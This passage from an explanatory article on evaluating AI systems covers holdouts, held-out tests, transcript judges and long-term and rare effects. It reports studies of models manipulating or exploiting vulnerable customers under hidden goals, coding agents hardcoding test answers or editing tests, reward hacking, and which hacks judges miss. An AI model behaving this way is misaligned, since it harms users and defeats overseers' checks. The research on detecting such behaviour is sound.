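- block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if A/B tests look good
- give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

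The general problem extends beyond one company. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which could distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written.

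These ratings don't come from a randomized experiment, so people who seek out such conversations may be more generous raters. The researchers also tested a model that scores replies during training. Its developers had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored replies with more potential for distortion above those with less.

### Persuasion by different means

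Randomized experiments on persuasion show why a company has to measure an AI system's methods as well as its results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, in which certain training methods made AI models up to 51% more persuasive on political issues. Training or prompting that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign that measured only changes of opinion would miss the drop in accuracy and count these models as a success.

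In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured results and methods separately. They randomly assigned 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to talk with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards arguing for one side. They gave two versions of the AI the same hidden goal of changing people's minds, but told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive anyone.

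In conversations about public policy, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the second. Both changed more opinions than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two, so someone who saw only the results could not have told which AI had manipulated more. The method did sometimes matter, such as in the health experiments, where the AI instructed to manipulate was better at reversing people's initial preferences.

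An AI system may also learn to mislead people without being told to. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. This is only about one more misleading pitch in 300, so honest changes must explain most of the model's advantage.

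Training for an audience's approval had mixed effects on disinformation in social media posts. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for the other.

Businesses can also give an assistant a goal that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 540 everyday situations. In one, an airline passenger who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it used the passenger's money problems as a reason to choose the voucher.

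Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the business's choice, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models exploited customers' distress or money problems to promote it. To check whether models were targeting vulnerable people, the researchers compared customers who said money was extremely tight with customers who said it was not an issue. In nine models with downloadable weights, an instruction to promote an option increased exploitation of the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for the first group than for the second.

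If the airline ran a holdout and counted accepted vouchers, it would find a large lift and save 270 dollars on each one. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether real customers would follow the advice, but they cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden goal raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated these advisers as helpful, so a satisfaction survey might not have revealed the harm. To detect such harm, the airline would have to compare what customers chose with what would have served them best.

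### Measuring the goal alongside the proxy

A developer can catch some reward hacking during training by tracking a measure of the goal that is not part of the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a system to show how the reward and such a measure diverge. One AI judge scored each answer for quality, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a planted feature, such as self-praise. The researchers trained a small model on the total score and recorded the quality score separately.

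In six of the eight training runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total score kept climbing while its quality score leveled off or fell. In one run on medical questions, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise dropped from 42.8 to 36.1 on a health benchmark. The same model reached 47.4 when trained without the bonus. Anyone watching only the total score would have thought the model trained with the bonus was improving.

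The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training, so a single early check could have missed it. The quality score also came from an AI judge, which may have been biased.

Owners usually can't score the true goal after every reply. If they could, they could use that score as the reward. But a measure that is too slow or expensive for training may still be practical for a test. The streaming service can't interview every subscriber, but it could interview 1,000 people from each group. It should not add the interview results to the assistant's reward, because the assistant could learn to influence the answers. When Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter the training data, their booking assistant switched from lying to a tactic that the judge was worse at recognizing.

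### Held-out tests for coding agents

Developers often reward a coding agent for passing automated tests, which run its program on sample inputs and check the answers. If the agent can read the tests, it can pass them by hardcoding the answers, so that its program recognizes those inputs and returns the expected results without solving the problem. Held-out tests are additional tests that the agent can't see. Unlike randomized holdouts, they don't withhold anything from people or measure a baseline.

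*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three leading coding agents from 2025 on 154 hard programming problems. It hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10. The agents could read or edit the remaining tests and the program that ran them. The table gives the results for the 145 problems with clear instructions. The counts were calculated from the published percentages and added up across the agents.

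| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Clear reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Other unwanted behavior | 8 | 3 | 25 |

Held-out tests flagged the nine solutions in the middle column. Four of these were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly, so nearly half the alarms were false. The tests also missed three of the five clear hacks. These misses did little damage, because two of the hacks had failed the visible tests, and in the third the agent had changed the testing program but its solution was correct.

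Three of the eight unwanted solutions that passed all the visible and hidden tests are more worrying, because they used shortcuts that would fail on other inputs. Hidden tests can catch a shortcut only if they include a case where it gives the wrong answer.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. The agents hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 attempts on these problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the clear ones. Developers should expect more cheating when an honest solution can't earn the reward.

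The researchers also checked whether the agents had edited the test files. This check detects tampering directly, but it wrongly flagged cases where Gemini solved a problem correctly and then deleted the testing program, apparently to clean up.

Another approach is to plant a loophole and monitor which models use it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added traps to 21 text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, so that software could record each use without relying on a judge's opinion. On average, 12 models used a loophole in 17% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models generally cheated more in harder games, and telling them not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The method detects only the use of planted loopholes, and it counts opening the answer file as cheating even if the model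 doesn't use the answer.

### Judges that read transcripts

A transcript judge is a language model that reads a record of another AI system's actions and decides whether that system cheated. Judges did very well in the EvilGenie experiments. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. But people reviewed few solutions that no detector had flagged, so they may have overlooked hacks that every detector missed.

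*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges on a much wider range of cases. It combined 11 public datasets and had six relatively inexpensive models judge 5,021 responses. The table covers the five models that completed the test. A false alarm is a clean response that the judge labels as reward hacking. The last column covers two datasets in which an AI agent used tools over many steps.

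| Judge | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on tool-use transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 80.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 83.0% |

The four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the tool-use transcripts than on the rest, mostly because they missed more hacks. Deployed agents increasingly do work that involves tools. The tool-use transcripts also differed from the rest in length, subject and labeling, so tool use may not be the only reason for the drop.

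Accuracy also depended on the type of hack. The four strongest judges correctly classified at least 98% of the examples in which a model rewrote the code that calculated its reward. They correctly classified only 54% to 72% of those in which a model interfered with its wider environment, for instance by changing a time limit, though this category had just 43 examples.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a hack, and a judge catches 90% of the hacks while raising false alarms on 2.2% of clean transcripts. It would flag 90 hacks and 218 clean transcripts. About seven in ten alarms would be false, and someone would have to review all 308.

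Manipulation in ordinary conversation is harder to recognize than cheating on a test. Jiang and colleagues asked judges to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The judges averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79% using the reply alone, and 83% when they could also read the customer's message.

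But the trained detectors made more mistakes with vulnerable customers, for whom the stakes were highest. In replies from open-weight models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative messages to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% for other customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies look alike because both mention the customer's troubles.

### What each method can catch

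| Way of inflating the reward | Randomized holdout | Held-out tests | Transcript judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking credit for what would have happened anyway | Catches it | Miss it | Misses it |
| Causing the outcome by unacceptable means | Catches it only if the test measures the real goal | Catch shortcuts that fail on new cases | Can catch it if the method is visible in the transcript |
| Corrupting the record | Catches it only with independent records | Catch it if the agent can't reach the hidden tests or their results | Can catch it if the transcript shows the change and the agent can't edit the transcript |

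Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug the day before a scheduled update would have fixed it anyway. The fix passes the hidden tests, and the transcript shows honest work. Only a comparison with similar bugs the agent did not handle would show that it made almost no difference. But if the agent hardcodes the answers to the visible tests, a holdout that counts passed tests will show a large lift, while hidden tests or a transcript judge will probably reveal the cheating.

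A transcript judge can't measure the harm a tactic causes either. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, far more manipulation did not lead to a detectably larger change in opinions. To know both how its system behaves and what effect it has, a company needs to measure each separately.

It can also use a transcript judge within a randomized test, which makes false alarms less of a problem. Suppose a company randomly assigns customers to a new or an old support agent and uses the same judge on both. The new agent manipulates customers in 2% of conversations and the old one in 0.5%. A judge that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean conversations would flag about 3.96% of the new agent's conversations and 2.64% of the old one's. Dividing the difference by the gap between the judge's two rates gives

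$$\frac{3.96-2.64}{0.90-0.022}\approx 1.5\text{ percentage points},$$

which is the true increase in manipulation. The company can estimate this increase even though most of the judge's alarms are false. But the calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors with both agents. If the new agent manipulates people more subtly, the judge will miss more of its manipulation, and the company will underestimate the increase. To check, the company could have people review a random sample of conversations from both agents, including ones the judge did not flag.

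## Delayed, rare and shared effects that a holdout can miss

A holdout can give the wrong answer even when a company measures the right outcome and keeps the records out of the system's reach. Some effects appear only after the test has ended. Others are too rare to notice, or also change how the held-out group behaves.

### Learning to ignore ads

If a search engine puts more ads on each page, people click more ads that day. If the ads are poor, people may gradually learn to ignore them, an effect researchers at Google call ads blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect, called ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they measured both.

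In an ordinary test, the group with more ads differs from the other group in two ways. It has more ads to click, and it has had a different experience of ads. Google separated the two by dividing the test into three periods:

1. Both groups see the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees the changed ads and the other sees the usual ones. Each browser stays in the same group throughout.
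3. Both groups see the same ads again. Any difference in clicking now comes from what people learned in the second period.

In an invented example, people who see two ads per page click 10 times per 100 searches, and adding a third ad raises this to 12. When everyone then sees two ads, the people who had been seeing three click only 9 times per 100 searches. The early comparison of 12 with 10 could not have shown that they were becoming 10% less willing to click.

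This design gives no result until the end, so Google ran a second experiment alongside it. Each day, Google randomly drew a new set of browsers from a large pool that almost always saw the usual ads, and showed them the changed ads for that day only. The long-term group saw the same changed ads but had months of exposure to them, so the difference in clicking between the two groups showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

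Across 10 changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level roughly exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Over two years, Google roughly halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

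One possible objection is that people whose browsers keep the same identifying cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that if this explained the results, there would be no reason for ad quality to predict them.

### Effects that grow or reverse

Learning can take much longer than three months. From June 2014 to April 2016, the music service Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of audio ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that each extra ad per hour cut listening time in the final month by about 2.1%. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and a one-month test would have measured only about a third of it.

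About 40% of the lost listening came from people who did not use Pandora at all in the final month. A test that measured hours only among active listeners would have missed this part. Simionato (2026) similarly warns in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* that a change can look good at first and neutral later, yet lose value overall because users leave.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, draw on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. On social media, according to participants, a change in how a site ranks content takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve like Google's, the share of it visible after *t* days is

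$$1-2^{-t/30}.$$

By the end of a one-week test, only about 15% of the effect has appeared.

Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction, but noted that systematic public evidence is scarce. Changes to content quality are one exception. Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one for clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. An optimizer rewarded for a month's activity could therefore have learned to show people more clickbait, and a month-long holdout would have measured the extra activity as lift.

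### AI help and later ability

AI assistants can also have delayed harms. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants use GPT-5 while practicing fraction problems, then removed it without warning. While they had the AI, these participants solved more problems than those without it. On the final three problems, which everyone did alone, they solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had never had it.

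That gap is probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the AI helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment used a test taken before the practice to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Scores were lowest among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, but these people chose how to use it, so asking for answers may not explain their low scores. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the experiment cannot show what happens after months of use.

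An earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high-school students used the older model GPT-4, found a similar reversal. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), access to the AI raised performance in math practice by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A company that counted only problems solved with its assistant would have recorded a large success.

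People's opinions of an assistant also change over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked with their assigned version every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

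People became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warmer versions, and four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. The researchers conclude that people will like such behavior less in the long run than the short-term preferences typically used to train AI suggest.

### Holdouts that run for years

A company can keep its holdout running long enough for slow effects to appear. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld nearly all ads from a random group of users, assigned when they open their accounts. In 2022, this group made up 0.5% of users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used it in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to study whether ads make Facebook less valuable to people. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta during the study.

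Researchers asked 53,166 people whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum of money, and carried out a small random share of the choices. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, but the median price they would accept was $31.04, compared with $31.95 for people without ads, a difference that was not statistically significant. Time spent would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much people valued Facebook, perhaps because ads lead people to other sites.

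The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days. If ads had driven some people off Facebook, their opinions would be missing, however long the holdout lasted.

Long holdouts have other weaknesses. The company keeps changing its system, so the result describes a series of versions, not the current one. Companies also tend to stop tests with very good or very bad early results, so the tests that continue are not typical. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, observes that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them mainly when there is a strong reason to expect behavior to change, for example because people take time to discover a feature.

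A system that learns can also prolong the effects of a brief change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a short-video platform showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and use of the platform stayed higher for weeks afterward. The researchers attribute this to the recommender learning from the campaign that these users liked celebrity videos and continuing to show them. If the platform had stopped measuring when the campaign ended, it would have missed the later effect.

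### Predicting the long run from early signals

Most companies can't wait for years, so they predict long-term results from short-term ones. A common tool is a surrogate index, a model that predicts the long-term outcome *Y* from early signals *S*, such as activity in the first week. Write *m*(*S*) for the model's prediction. The estimated long-term effect is

$$E[m(S)\mid \text{treated}]-E[m(S)\mid \text{held out}].$$

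Suppose that 80% of a streaming service's active first-week users later renew, compared with 50% of everyone else. A new assistant raises the share of active users from 40% to 50%. The model predicts a gain of 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 3 percentage points in renewals.

This is correct only if the assistant affects renewals entirely through first-week activity, and if activity itself causes renewals. Perhaps active users renew because they have more free time. An assistant that pesters people with notifications to get them to open the app might then produce no extra renewals, or even put people off renewing.

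One workshop participant described such a case to Sigerson and colleagues. In past experiments, engagement after 7 days may predict engagement after 60 days. If someone then optimizes 7-day engagement as a proxy reward by sending a notification every seventh day, it stops predicting 60-day engagement.

Simple substitutes for long-term outcomes can still work well. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that Netflix compared predictions made after 14 days with outcomes after 63 days for 1,098 versions tested in 200 experiments, and that the conclusions agreed 95% of the time. But *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that only 79% of the launches the predictions recommended matched later decisions, and that the predictions identified only 65% of the versions worth launching.

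These figures are compatible if few versions were worth launching. If one in ten was, predictions with those success rates would match the later decision about 95% of the time, but rejecting every version would match it 90% of the time.

Aiming at the long-term outcome can also mean accepting a worse short-term score. In a test reported by *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a recommender designed around 60-day results produced 7% more active days per recommendation shown. It also led to slightly fewer discoveries of new shows, so a company judging it on discoveries would have rejected it.

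### Events too rare to count

Suppose an AI assistant gives dangerous medical advice to 1 in 100,000 users. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a test needs *n* users, where

$$1-(1-p)^n=0.95,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

With *p* = 0.00001, *n* is about 300,000. The same arithmetic gives the "rule of three" used in medicine. If an event happens to none of *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. A test with 300,000 users and no cases is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among 100 million users. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and for how long, because a count of zero can mean that no one recorded the events.

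Seeing one case is much easier than showing that the system caused it. If the event also happens to 1 in 100,000 people without the assistant, and the assistant doubles the risk, a test with 300,000 people per group would produce, on average, three cases in the holdout and six in the other group. Chance could easily produce that difference. The sample-size formula used earlier gives about 2.4 million people per group for 80% power. If the assistant raised the risk by only 50%, the test would need about 7.9 million per group.

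For a harm that is serious and easy to recognize, investigating individual cases may be more practical than waiting for a statistically significant difference.

### When one group affects the other

A holdout measures the baseline only if the treatment does not affect the held-out group. Held-out people can see ads through shared devices and households, and the two groups can affect each other even when no held-out person sees an ad.

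In an invented example, a shop has two groups of 10,000 customers, and each group would buy 500 pairs of shoes if no one saw ads. The shop shows ads to one group and holds out the other. In one case, popular sizes sell out because people who saw the ads buy some of the pairs that held-out customers would have bought. In another, people who saw the ads recommend the shoes to friends in the holdout.

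| | Shoes sell out | Friends recommend them |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases in the group with ads | 560 | 560 |
| Purchases in the holdout | 460 | 530 |
| Measured gain from the ads | 100 | 30 |
| Gain per group if everyone saw the ads | 20 | 90 |

The last row is calculated from *a*, the effect of the ads on the group that sees them, and *c*, their effect on the other group. The test measures *a* − *c*. If both groups see ads, each is affected by its own ads and the other group's, for a total of *a* + *c*, assuming the effects simply add up. In the first case, *a* is 60 and *c* is −40, so the test measures 100, five times the effect of 20 when everyone sees the ads. In the second, *a* is still 60 but *c* is 30, so the test measures 30, a third of the full effect of 90.

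Sellers compete for buyers' attention. If an AI tool helps some sellers write better listings, they may take buyers from sellers without the tool, and the marketplace as a whole may gain little.

Airbnb measured this kind of bias by running the same pricing experiment two ways. One version randomized individual listings, and the other randomized clusters of similar listings, which compete mostly with each other. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) estimates that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect found by randomizing individual listings. The paper describes its method as giving a lower bound on the bias.

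A company can likewise randomize whole regions, separate markets or groups of friends, so that most of the people who affect each other get the same treatment. The cost is precision, because people in one cluster tend to behave alike. With clusters of *m* people, the required sample grows by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same cluster. With 1,000 people per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 11. The earlier test of loyal customers, which needed about 25,600 people per group, would need about 281,000.

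In simulations based on Airbnb data, *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found that randomizing clusters removed up to 62% of the bias but made the estimates much less precise. Larger clusters contain more of the interference but leave fewer clusters to compare. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) notes that some interference usually remains whatever the cluster size, because people have friends and competitors in other clusters.

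Treated users' data can also change what held-out users see if one recommender trains on data from both groups. The company could train a separate model for each group, but each model would have less training data than the one the company eventually launches, so it might perform differently.

### Harm hidden by an average

Suppose an assistant raises the share of customers who solve their problems by 5 percentage points among 90% of customers, but lowers it by 20 points among the other 10%, who are less fluent in its language. The average effect is a gain of 2.5 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20), so the company would see an improvement even though the less fluent group is much worse off. The same can happen when a system manipulates a small number of vulnerable users.

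The company can look for this by calculating the lift separately for each group, if it records the relevant characteristic. But the standard error of an estimate for a tenth of the customers is about three times that of the estimate for everyone, so the company could miss a smaller harm.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely, just as frequent checks do. If the assistant affects no one and the company tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on who could plausibly be harmed, and to confirm any unexpected finding with new data.

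Even a perfect comparison of groups cannot show how many individuals a system harms. In the earlier support-agent example, 52% of customers with the agent solved their problems, compared with 45% without it. The agent could have produced these totals by helping 7% of customers and harming no one, or by helping 52% and harming 45%. We cannot tell which happened because no one can observe the same customer both with and without the agent.

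### People and conditions outside the test

Short tests also include too many heavy users, as Sigerson and colleagues point out. A daily visitor will almost certainly appear in a one-week test, but someone who visits about once a month has less than a one-in-four chance. If an assistant helps regular visitors and confuses occasional ones, the test will make it look better than it is. The company can run the test longer or give occasional visitors more weight in the analysis, but it will still have no data on people who never appeared in the test.

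The population also changes. A support agent tested on existing customers in March may later handle new customers, holiday orders and a product released after the test. A holdout gives no direct evidence about situations that did not arise while it ran, including how a system that can recognize a test would behave when it isn't being tested.
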